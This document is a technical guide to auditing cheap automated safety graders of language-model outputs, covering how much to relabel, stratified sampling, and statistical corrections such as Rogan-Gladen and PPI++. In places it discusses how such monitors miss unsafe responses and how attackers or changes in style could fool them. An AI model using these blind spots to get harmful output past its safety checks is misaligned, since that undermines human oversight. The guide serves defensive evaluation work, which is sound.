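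Finally, the judge's exact model version, prompt, settings and the code that reads its verdict have to stay the same throughout a comparison. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proposes recording these details on a "Judge Card", along with the number of repeated runs and the date of the audit. An update to grading software can change a prompt without the team noticing. The evaluation package DeepEval removed the words "otherwise I WILL DIE" from two of its judge prompts between versions 4.1.5 and 4.2.0. If the judge has to change, the team can run the old and new versions on the same human-labelled sample before comparing new rates with old ones.

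## Auditing the cheap grader: what to relabel and how much

In an audit, the reference judge relabels a sample of the responses the proxy graded. The sample has to include responses the proxy passed, because any unsafe responses it missed are among them.

### Why flagged responses aren't enough

Relabelling only the flagged responses measures the proxy's precision but not its recall. In the running example, the proxy flagged 60 of model A's 10,000 responses. A team that relabelled all 60 would find 40 unsafe ones, for a precision of 67%. The team still couldn't calculate recall, which also depends on how many unsafe responses are among the 9,940 that the proxy passed.

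*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of results consistent with a partial set of labels. Here, with labels only on the flagged responses, the total number of unsafe responses could be anywhere from 40 to 9,980, so recall could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors often do a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so studies know little about the cancers that scans miss. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

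| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them represent about 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 of 117, or 57%.

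People can also mistake high precision for high recall. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but they found only 20% of all the relevant documents.

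A related bias appears when a team has human raters check the flagged responses but a model check the passed ones. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this differential verification and notes that it can bias the results in either direction. The team should therefore use the same reference standard to label both groups.

### An audit in six steps

Grossman and Cormack wrote their procedure for lawyers who use software to find documents for a court case, but most of it also works for safety grading.

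1. Write down what counts as unsafe, and fix the definition before the main labelling starts. Wan and colleagues wrote theirs after a pilot round, then labelled all 1,040 responses without changing it.
2. Store the proxy's verdict on every response, along with its score, raw output, version and threshold.
3. Divide the responses into strata, which are groups that don't overlap. The most important division is between flagged and passed responses. Others are by target model, attack type, language and severity of the possible harm.
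4. Draw a random sample from every stratum, and record the size of both the stratum and the sample.
5. Shuffle the samples together and label them without showing the labellers the proxy's verdicts.
6. Weight the results by the size of each stratum.

Using too many strata makes the audit too expensive. Two verdicts, four models, five attacks and ten languages give 400 strata, which would take 10,000 labels at 25 per stratum. A team can start with two strata, flagged and passed responses, and split them further only where it suspects that the proxy's error rates differ. It can also label every passed response on the most dangerous topics, such as toxin design, because the weights account for the higher sampling rate.

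Hiding the grader's verdicts matters because people who know a verdict tend to be influenced by it. Grossman and Cormack warn that even the order of the items can reveal the verdicts. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take audio input, did not tell its annotators the model's identity, the judge's verdict or whether the defence was active.

### How many passed responses to label

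The proxy passed 9,940 responses, including 60 unsafe ones. If the team labels a random sample of 300 of these responses, it should find about two unsafe ones, but there is a 16% chance that it finds none.

If a random sample of the passed responses contains no unsafe ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the unsafe share of all passed responses. The limit is the largest share p that would still produce a sample of n responses with none unsafe at least 5% of the time. It satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 300 labels, up to 1% of the passed responses could be unsafe, or about 99.

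The table shows what larger samples could establish if they also contained no unsafe responses. The recall figures use the 40 unsafe responses that the proxy caught.

| Passed responses labelled | Chance of finding none of the 60 | Misses still possible if none found | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16% | 99 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 30 | 57% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 10 | 80% |

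Even 3,000 labels with no misses would not establish a recall of 90%. Grossman and Cormack label 1,600 of the documents that software excluded but only 400 of those it selected, because relevant documents are much rarer among the excluded ones.

They also warn against reporting only elusion, the lawyers' term for the share of excluded documents that are relevant. In the running example, 0.6% of the passed responses are unsafe, but that figure would be only 1% if the grader never flagged anything.

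Estimates of recall are unstable when the audit finds only a few misses. In the 500-patient example, if the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers found that a single missed case would have lowered the sensitivity reported in a published study of a cervical cancer test from 100% to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study that found 32 missed cases reported a sensitivity of 65%. If the study had found anywhere from 25 to 40 missed cases, that figure would have stayed between 62% and 68%.

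To estimate recall reasonably precisely, auditors should therefore aim to find a few dozen misses. With random sampling alone, finding 30 of the 60 misses would require labelling about half of the passed responses, or nearly 5,000.

### Using a second signal to find misses

A second cheap grader can narrow the search for misses if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it marks 500 of the passed responses as suspicious, and these include 50 of the 60 misses. Labelling a random 300 of the 500 would find about 30 misses, compared with about two if the 300 were drawn from all the passed responses.

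In the study by Wan and colleagues, disagreement between graders was a good signal of which responses to relabel. The eight graders disagreed about 112 of 1,040 responses, and those included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that the human annotator found. Labelling 11% of the responses would have found 81% of the successes. The other nine successes were among the responses on which all eight graders agreed, ten of which every grader had flagged.

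A second signal can do much worse if it shares the proxy's weaknesses, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often did, so the audit still needs a sample of the responses that both graders passed. The next table shows a likely result for the running example.

| Stratum | Responses | Labelled | Unsafe found | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the proxy | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
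| Passed, but suspicious | 500 | 300 | 30 | 50 |
| Passed by both graders | 9,440 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 660 | 70 | 90 |

The last column comes from the weighted estimator

estimated unsafe responses = Σ Nₕ × uₕ / nₕ

where Nₕ is the number of responses in stratum h, nₕ is the number labelled and uₕ is the number of those that are unsafe. Estimated recall is the total for the flagged strata divided by the total for all strata, or 40/90 = 44%. The estimated unsafe rate is 0.9%. Without the weights, the audit would have given a recall of 57% and an unsafe rate of 10.6%, because it deliberately labelled so many suspicious responses.

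The estimate is slightly off because the last stratum contains ten unsafe responses. A sample of 300 has a 72% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, that response counts as 31, which raises the estimated total to 121 and lowers the recall to 33%. The estimated total is right on average, but one label in a large, thinly sampled stratum can change it a lot. Two people should check any label with that much weight.

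At the prices given earlier, 660 verdicts would cost about $9 from Claude Fable 5.2 or $1,100 from crowd workers. A team could have the model label all 660 and pay people to check the misses and a random sample of the rest.

### Dividing the labels between strata

The best division of labels depends on where the uncertainty is. The variance of the estimated total is

Σ Nₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ² / nₕ

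where Sₕ² is the variance of the true labels within stratum h, or roughly p(1 − p) if a share p of its responses are unsafe. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when nₕ is roughly proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ, a rule called Neyman allocation. The table compares three ways to spend 600 labels on the passed responses. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses, which is truly 60.

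| Labels on the 500 suspicious responses | Labels on the other 9,440 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (proportional to size) | 570 | 29 misses |
| 300 (equal) | 300 | 18 misses |
| 200 (Neyman) | 400 | 17 misses |

Ignoring the strata gives a typical error of about 30, and sampling in proportion to their size is hardly better. Dividing the sample equally among the strata is almost as good as the best division, and it finds about ten more misses that the team can read to learn what the proxy gets wrong.

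Choi and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got an equal number of labels and 2.46 points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size. A plain random sample, with no grouping, would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not grouping at all. Most answers were in a few large groups, which had enough wrong answers to contribute most of the uncertainty. In the safety example, the misses are rare and most of them are in a small group.

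A team doesn't know the unsafe share of each stratum in advance, but it can label about 50 responses from each and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the strata.

### Two audits that divided by the wrong total

Two published audits calculated the false negative rate by dividing the misses by all the responses, not just the unsafe ones.

| Audit | Responses labelled | Unsafe responses missed | Published false negative rate | Share of unsafe responses missed |
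|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 3 of 186 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future* | 270 | 26 of about 194 | 9.6% | 13% |

The second audit comes from *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in language models. We can calculate the number of unsafe responses from its published precision and error counts. The mistake makes little difference here because unsafe responses were common in both samples. But in the running example, it would make a false negative rate of 60% look like 0.6%.

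The judge in *SARSteer* also wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that the defence probably works even better than measured. The first conclusion follows from the counts if the sample is representative. The second also requires the judge to have similar error rates with and without the defence. The audit covered both conditions, so a separate confusion table for each would test this.

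Human labels limit the recall that even a good grader can reach. According to Grossman and Cormack, two equally competent teams of legal reviewers typically agree on only about 70% of the documents that either team calls relevant. They suggest having a second team label the sample independently. If the grader agrees with the first team as well as the second team does, most of its remaining errors may be differences of interpretation.

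### When the proxy decides what the judge sees

Many teams save money by sending the expensive judge only the responses that the cheap grader flags. The judge can then correct false alarms but not misses, because it never sees the responses that the grader passed.

In the running example, a perfect judge would confirm 40 of the 60 flags. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 40%. The reported unsafe rate would fall from 0.6% to 0.4%, further from the true rate of 1%, because the false alarms had been offsetting some of the misses. If the judge caught only 90% of the unsafe responses it saw, combined recall would be 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

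Lowering the first stage's threshold can help a lot. If the proxy also sent the 500 suspicious responses to the judge, the judge would see 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. Grading the resulting 560 responses with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $8, compared with $140 for all 10,000. Grading a random sample of 300 from the rest would cost another $4 and would show whether the first stage had started missing many more unsafe responses.

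In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two-stage systems at Anthropic for detecting requests about biological weapons. The best cheap first stages, which reused computations from the model they protected, cut the cost of classification more than tenfold with little loss of performance on a fixed test set. The researchers warn that this result may not hold against attackers, who might find the first stage easier to fool than the second.

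They could measure recall without searching the passed requests because their test set included about 6,500 prompts that they treated as harmful. About 4,000 came from a fixed set of dangerous questions. The other 2,500 came from human red-teamers and were included only if another classifier had judged the model's response harmful. Jailbreaks that fooled that classifier are therefore missing from the test, which is a form of verification bias.

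### Targeted tests

A random audit can easily miss a rare failure, so a team should also test for the failures it expects. These tests are narrower in scope than a random audit.

| Test | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same content in a new style | How often the style changes the verdict | How common the style is in real responses |
| Planted unsafe responses | Recall on responses like the planted ones | Recall on other unsafe responses |
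| Searches of the passed responses | Whether the proxy misses a certain kind of harm | How many such misses there are |
| Sets of items that graders get wrong | Which grader handles hard cases better | Ordinary accuracy or the unsafe rate |
| Label-saving selection | How well a judge's scores correlate with human scores | Recall when unsafe responses are rare |

The style test by Zhou and colleagues, with eight graders and 600 replies, cost under $10 in model fees. They counted verdicts that changed from unsafe to safe separately from those that changed in the other direction. They only added fixed text to the replies, so a program could check that each original reply was still there, byte for byte. Having a model rewrite the replies, as Eiras and colleagues did, covers more styles, but people then have to check that the harmful content is still there.

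Planted items are known unsafe responses that a team mixes in with the ordinary ones. If the proxy catches 45 of 50, its recall on that kind of response is probably between 78% and 97%. Old benchmark responses make poor plants if the new model tends to put warnings before its harmful content. Confirmed unsafe responses from the new model are better, as long as the team didn't find them through the proxy's flags. The team can also add planted items to the human raters' sample, because raters may become careless after reading hundreds of safe responses.

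The team can search the passed responses for signs of specific harms. If the evaluation includes requests for phishing emails, the team could look for "Dear customer" or a request to confirm a password. Grossman and Cormack recommend such searches because a review can find most relevant documents and still miss a small, important category. Misses found this way don't belong in the weighted estimate unless the team treats the search results as their own stratum and samples from them at random.

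*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) built a set of 240 difficult items by deliberately including many on which automated judges disagreed. Two raters found that only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%. As the paper notes, the share of harmful items in the set is not an attack success rate. A team that oversamples disputed items can still estimate that rate if it knows each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

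### What Metric Match can save

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of human labels by choosing a more representative sample. Several other models first score every item, which costs little. The method calculates how strongly their scores correlate with those of the judge under test. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which these correlations are closest to their values for the full set. People label only that subset, and the team calculates the judge's correlation with their scores.

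Compared with random selection, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In the medical example, it saved 25 expert labels, worth $1,041.67 at $500 an hour. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and with 50 labels it did so in less than half of the trials for two of the four correlation measures. It is most useful when a team can afford only five or ten labels.

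The tests used stories, summaries and medical texts scored on short scales, so they don't show whether the method works for rare safety failures. It probably wouldn't help much in the running example, where a random subset of 50 responses has a 60% chance of containing no unsafe ones. Picking one of 20 such subsets by correlation doesn't ensure that it contains enough unsafe responses to measure recall. Unell and colleagues warn against treating this kind of reliability as accuracy.

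Metric Match also did better than stratified sampling in these tests, but the stratified version took equal numbers from each score level and didn't reweight the results to reflect how common each level was. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against a properly weighted audit.

### When to audit again

An audit measures the proxy's errors on one set of responses under one set of conditions. A new audit is needed when:

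- the target model changes, including through fine-tuning or a new system prompt
- the evaluation adds new attacks, languages or kinds of harm
- the proxy's model version, prompt, threshold, input limit or output parser changes
- the definition of "unsafe" or the reference judge changes
- the team starts to use the proxy's score for selection or optimisation
- the flagging rate, the share of unreadable outputs or the rate of disagreement with a second grader changes by more than chance would explain.

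A proxy can get worse while its flagging rate stays steady. In the earlier example of a cheaper pipeline, the unsafe rate doubled while the proxy's recall halved, so the reported rate didn't change. Labelling a small random sample of passed responses in every evaluation would give the team some chance of noticing such a change.

If only the proxy changes, the team doesn't need new labels. It can run the new version on the responses it has already labelled and keep the old weights. But if it uses those labels to choose among many versions, it needs new labels to test the one it chooses.

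To compare two graders on new responses, Grossman and Cormack divide the responses into those flagged by both graders, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. They label 600 from each of the four groups. The last group is essential for estimating recall because it contains the failures that both graders missed.

### Does the decision change?

The most important check is whether the team would make the same decision using the reference judge. The team should write down its decision rule before it sees the new labels, so that the labels can't influence the rule.

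In the running example, the proxy makes model B look twice as safe as model A, so a team that wants the safer model would choose B. Grading all 20,000 responses with Claude Fable 5.2 as the reference judge would cost about $280 and, if its verdicts were accurate, would show that the two models are equally unsafe.

The reference judge can also lead to a different choice just by chance. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the graders disagreed about which of four target models was safest, but the models' unsafe rates were close together. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the replies, six of the seven language-model graders ranked the same model safest in only 39% to 85% of samples. A team should therefore resample the audited responses within each stratum and check how often its own decision changes.

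An audit may not need to estimate the exact unsafe rate to decide whether a model meets a release threshold. Suppose the team will release model A only if its unsafe rate is below 0.7%. The proxy's estimate of 0.6% would allow the release. The audit confirmed 40 unsafe responses among those flagged and estimated 50 in the suspicious stratum, with an approximate 95% interval of 39 to 61. Even at the low end of that interval, and with no unsafe responses in the last stratum, the unsafe rate would be 0.79%, so the team can reject the release without labelling more responses.

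If the threshold were 5%, the same audit would support the release. The last stratum could still contain about 94 unsafe responses, but even with 61 in the suspicious stratum, the total would be 195, or about 2%.

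## Correcting the reported rate for grader error

An audit estimates the proxy's recall and specificity, which a team can then use to estimate the true unsafe rate from the rate the proxy reported. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the reported rate, with the false positive rate written as 1 − specificity:

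reported rate = recall × unsafe rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − unsafe rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the unsafe rate gives

reported rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × unsafe rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the unsafe rate gives

unsafe rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it the same way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The numerator removes the false alarms. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, then scales up the remainder to account for the misses.

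In the running example, the proxy has a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.998, and it reported a rate of 0.6% for model A. The corrected rate is (0.006 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.004 / 0.398, or 1%, which is the true rate.

The answer depends heavily on specificity. If the team rounds 0.998 up to 1, the corrected rate becomes 0.006 / 0.40, or 1.5%. An ordinary calibration set can't measure specificity this precisely. Suppose the team knows the recall exactly and estimates specificity from 300 safe responses:

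| False alarms among 300 safe responses | Chance of this result | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10% | −0.2% |

None of these results is the true rate, and one is negative. According to Edwards and colleagues, an estimate below 0 or above 1 means that the reported rate could not have come from that combination of recall and specificity. There may be too little calibration data, or it may not apply to the responses being graded. A team that replaces a negative estimate with zero hides the problem and reports the model as perfectly safe.

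A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same problem. In an East African study, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants. The estimate of its specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The correction lowered the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

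A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to model judges and give its approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the reported rate from n responses, θ is the corrected rate, s is the specificity measured on m₀ safe responses, and r is the recall measured on m₁ unsafe ones. With 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe responses in the calibration set, model A's corrected rate has a standard error of 0.42 points, so its 95% interval is about 0.2% to 1.8%. The specificity term contributes 70% of the variance.

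For a fixed number of labels, this variance is smallest with about nine safe responses for every unsafe one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample, such as ten responses of each kind, and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Ten safe responses are far too few to estimate a false positive rate of 0.2%, so a team that studies rare harms needs a larger pilot.

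### Correcting with precision alone

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the proxy's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with attack success rates. For model A, this gives 0.6% × 67% = 0.4%, the same rate as when a perfect judge checks only the flagged responses. Both methods correct for false alarms but not for misses.

Dividing by recall brings the misses back:

unsafe rate = reported rate × precision / recall

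For model A, the formula gives 0.4% / 0.40 = 1%. It gives the same answer as Rogan-Gladen on the responses used to measure precision and recall.

The two corrections differ when a team applies them to other responses, because precision changes with the unsafe rate. Suppose a safer model gives unsafe responses 0.1% of the time and the proxy keeps the same recall and specificity. The proxy would report a rate of 0.24%. Using model A's precision of 67% would give a corrected rate of 0.4%, four times the true rate, while Rogan-Gladen would give 0.1%. The recall and false positive rates that Mu reports for six jailbreak graders are therefore more useful for correcting another team's results than the graders' precision.

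### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the trusted labels instead of the proxy's rate. The team estimates the unsafe rate from a random sample of labelled responses, then uses the proxy's verdicts to adjust the estimate in case the sample is unrepresentative by chance. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) improves the method by basing the size of the adjustment on how informative the proxy is.

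Suppose the team labels a random 1,000 of model A's 10,000 responses.

1. It finds 14 unsafe responses, or 1.4%. This is already an unbiased estimate, but by chance it is too high.
2. The proxy flagged 9 of these 1,000 responses, or 0.90%.
3. The proxy flagged 51 of the other 9,000, or 0.57%.
4. The labelled sample contains more than its share of flagged responses, so it probably contains too many unsafe ones as well. The team lowers its estimate accordingly.

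The formula is

estimate = unsafe share of the labelled sample + λ × (flagging rate on the rest − flagging rate on the labelled sample)

With λ = 0, the team ignores the proxy. With λ = 1, it gets the original PPI estimate. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance:

λ = covariance of labels and verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of verdicts]

In this formula, n is the number of labelled responses and N is the number of unlabelled ones. If 6 of the 9 flagged responses in the sample are unsafe, λ is 0.89. The estimate is then 1.4% + 0.89 × (0.57% − 0.90%), or 1.1%. If the proxy's verdicts were random, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 1.4%.

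Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is the same formula with λ = 1/J. In this sample, J is about 0.43, so λ is 2.35 and the estimate falls to 0.6%. A chance difference in flagging rates changes the Rogan-Gladen estimate much more.

The next table gives the typical error of each method with 1,000 random labels and 9,000 unlabelled responses. The figures come from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and use the proxy's true error rates on model A.

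| Method | λ | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 0.31 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.29 |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.51 | 0.57 |

These errors are approximate because the sample would contain only about ten unsafe responses. Even so, Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the proxy's other 9,000 verdicts. PPI++ gets the precision of about 1,300 labels from 1,000, a useful but modest saving.

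Choosing which responses to label can help more. The stratified audit in the previous section, which used a second grader to find suspicious responses, had a typical error of about 0.2 points with only 660 labels. A team can combine stratified sampling with PPI++, but because the formula above assumes a simple random sample, it then has to weight each labelled response according to its chance of selection.

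### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues recommend different estimators because they have different calibration sets in mind.

Lee and colleagues consider a calibration set whose true unsafe rate differs from that of the responses being graded. This is common in safety work, because a set of confirmed jailbreaks and refusals may be half unsafe. The proxy would flag about 20.1% of such a set. Plain PPI would then estimate model A's unsafe rate as 50% + (0.6% − 20.1%), or 30.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%, because recall and specificity can stay the same when the proportion of unsafe responses changes.

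In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true rate of the graded items at 50% and varied the calibration set's rate from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased, but the PPI estimator became biased. However, the simulation held the judge's error rates constant, and real error rates often change with the target model, attack or language.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of those being graded. They then prove that plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator can beat PPI++ without further assumptions. In their simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's recall and specificity were both only 60%.

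Another test of the methods used human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 comparisons, 10% of which formed the calibration set. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time. In several cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained it. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as intended, with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they were far wider, averaging 0.76 to 0.96 when win rates can only range from 0 to 1.

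PPI++ clearly beat Rogan-Gladen here, but it probably gained nothing from the judges. With 41 to 49 human labels and no judge, a 90% interval for a win rate near one half would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added little information.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar result for Rogan-Gladen. On Chatbot Arena, none of their seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. Judges need to be most accurate when harms are rare. By their formula, if 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs more than 99% of each for Rogan-Gladen to give a better estimate than a random sample with the same number of labels.

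PPI++ is therefore the better default for a team that can label a random sample of outputs from the model it is testing. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the calibration set has a different unsafe rate from those outputs, provided the team has evidence that the proxy's error rates are similar on both.

### Borrowing another model's calibration

The grader's error rates on model A don't carry over to model B, so using them to correct B's rate gives the wrong answer. The proxy reported 0.3% for B. With A's recall and specificity, the corrected rate is (0.003 − 0.002) / 0.398, or about 0.25%, but B's true rate is 1%. The correction makes B look four times as safe as A, up from twice as safe, although the two models are equally unsafe.

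Sharing one calibration between two models can't fix a wrong ranking. The specificity terms cancel in the comparison, leaving

corrected difference = reported difference / J

As long as the proxy is better than chance, this enlarges the reported difference without changing its sign. Fiedler found an example with real models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

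| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

With the shared calibration, both judges wrongly put Qwen far ahead, and the intervals make this result look certain. Separate calibrations remove the false certainty, but they make the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to use.

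PPI++ gets the direction right but overstates the lead. An unlucky draw of calibration questions is a more likely explanation than Fiedler's, which is that no estimator is reliable when the judge is so poor. PPI++ is essentially unbiased when the labeled questions are chosen at random, however bad the judge is. Both judges' estimates used the same random third of the questions for calibration, so one unrepresentative draw would have affected both.

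### Two checks based on Youden's J

Fiedler proposes two checks before a team relies on a corrected rate. The first is whether J is large enough for a stable estimate. The second, for when two models share a calibration, is whether the difference in the judge's J between the two models, ΔJ, is close to zero. Both J and ΔJ need confidence intervals. Fiedler treats the checks as warnings and sets no pass mark.

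The checks would have caught the biology failure. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The checks can also detect the problem with model B, where the proxy's J is 0.10, compared with 0.40 on model A.

An interval for ΔJ that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a correction between models is safe. On maths questions, the intervals for ΔJ included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both leads excluded a tie. Checking ΔJ also requires labels for both models, so the team has to do some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

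For rare harms, ΔJ has a more basic weakness. Fiedler derives the bias from using another model's calibration:

bias = [θ × Δrecall − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity] / J

Here θ is the true rate of the model being corrected, each Δ is the proxy's recall or specificity on that model minus its value on the calibration model, and J comes from the calibration model. For model B, recall is 0.30 lower and specificity is the same, so the bias is 0.01 × (−0.30) / 0.398, or −0.75 percentage points. This is the whole gap between the corrected rate of 0.25% and the true rate of 1%.

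When 1% of responses are unsafe, a change in specificity affects the reported rate 99 times as much as an equal change in recall, but J weights the two equally. Suppose that on a third model, also 1% unsafe, the proxy's recall is one point higher than on model A and its specificity is one point lower. ΔJ is then zero, but correcting the third model's reported rate with model A's calibration would give 3.5% instead of 1%. A team should therefore compare recall and specificity separately.

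### Calibrating scores and testing each system

Many graders return a score instead of a verdict. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a three-step method for correcting scores and testing whether the correction still works on a new system.

1. A reference judge scores a small random sample of one system's responses. The team fits a curve that converts the cheap judge's scores into the reference scores to expect. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. For example, if responses with a cheap score of 80 average 65 from the reference judge, the curve converts 80 to 65. The team can also include response length, because cheap judges often favour long answers.
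2. The cheap judge scores all the responses from every system, and the team converts and averages the scores. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the curve.
3. The reference judge scores another 50 to 200 responses from each new system. The team subtracts the converted scores from the reference scores to get the residuals. If their mean differs significantly from zero, the curve doesn't work for that system.

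Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. Four were Llama models with ordinary prompts, and one was instructed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 the reference, so the experiment measured general quality as judged by GPT-5, not safety or human opinion.

Without calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true average in none of 50 repeated trials, but with the curve and a suitable interval, they contained it about 95% of the time. Calibration improved the ranking much less. The raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 92% after calibration, or 94% when the curve included length.

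The curve came from the ordinary base system. The other three ordinary systems passed the residual test, but the deliberately unhelpful one failed because its converted scores overstated its quality by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan decline to report an absolute score when a system fails this test. They still report the ranking, since the unhelpful system came last either way.

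They put the cost at $4.05, one fourteenth of the $55 needed to have GPT-5 score everything. This excludes the residual tests, which they say add 10% to 20%. At the same prices, 50 to 200 more GPT-5 scores for each of the other four systems would add $0.44 to $1.76, or 11% to 43%. Having GPT-5 score everything would then cost 9 to 12 times as much, so the saving would still be large.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 human preferences. Their method's average error was 0.004 and Rogan-Gladen's was 0.061, partly because turning scores into verdicts discards information. But when they changed the balance of the calibration set, their method's estimates were off by up to 0.14, while Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below 0.007. The second result supports Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan-Gladen.

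The residual test is harder to use for rare harms. If a model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, a random sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of containing none. The unsafe rate measured on that many responses has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the test would usually miss an error as large as the unsafe rate. Because the test uses an average, errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A curve that makes a model look too safe in Swahili and too dangerous in English could still pass. Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate tests for subgroups where this matters, and each subgroup needs its own labels.

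### When to withhold a corrected rate

A team shouldn't publish a corrected rate if nobody has labelled responses that the proxy passed from the model being evaluated, because recall is then either unknown or taken from another model. It also shouldn't publish one if it has used the proxy to select prompts, responses or models since collecting the labels, because selection favours the responses that the proxy misses.

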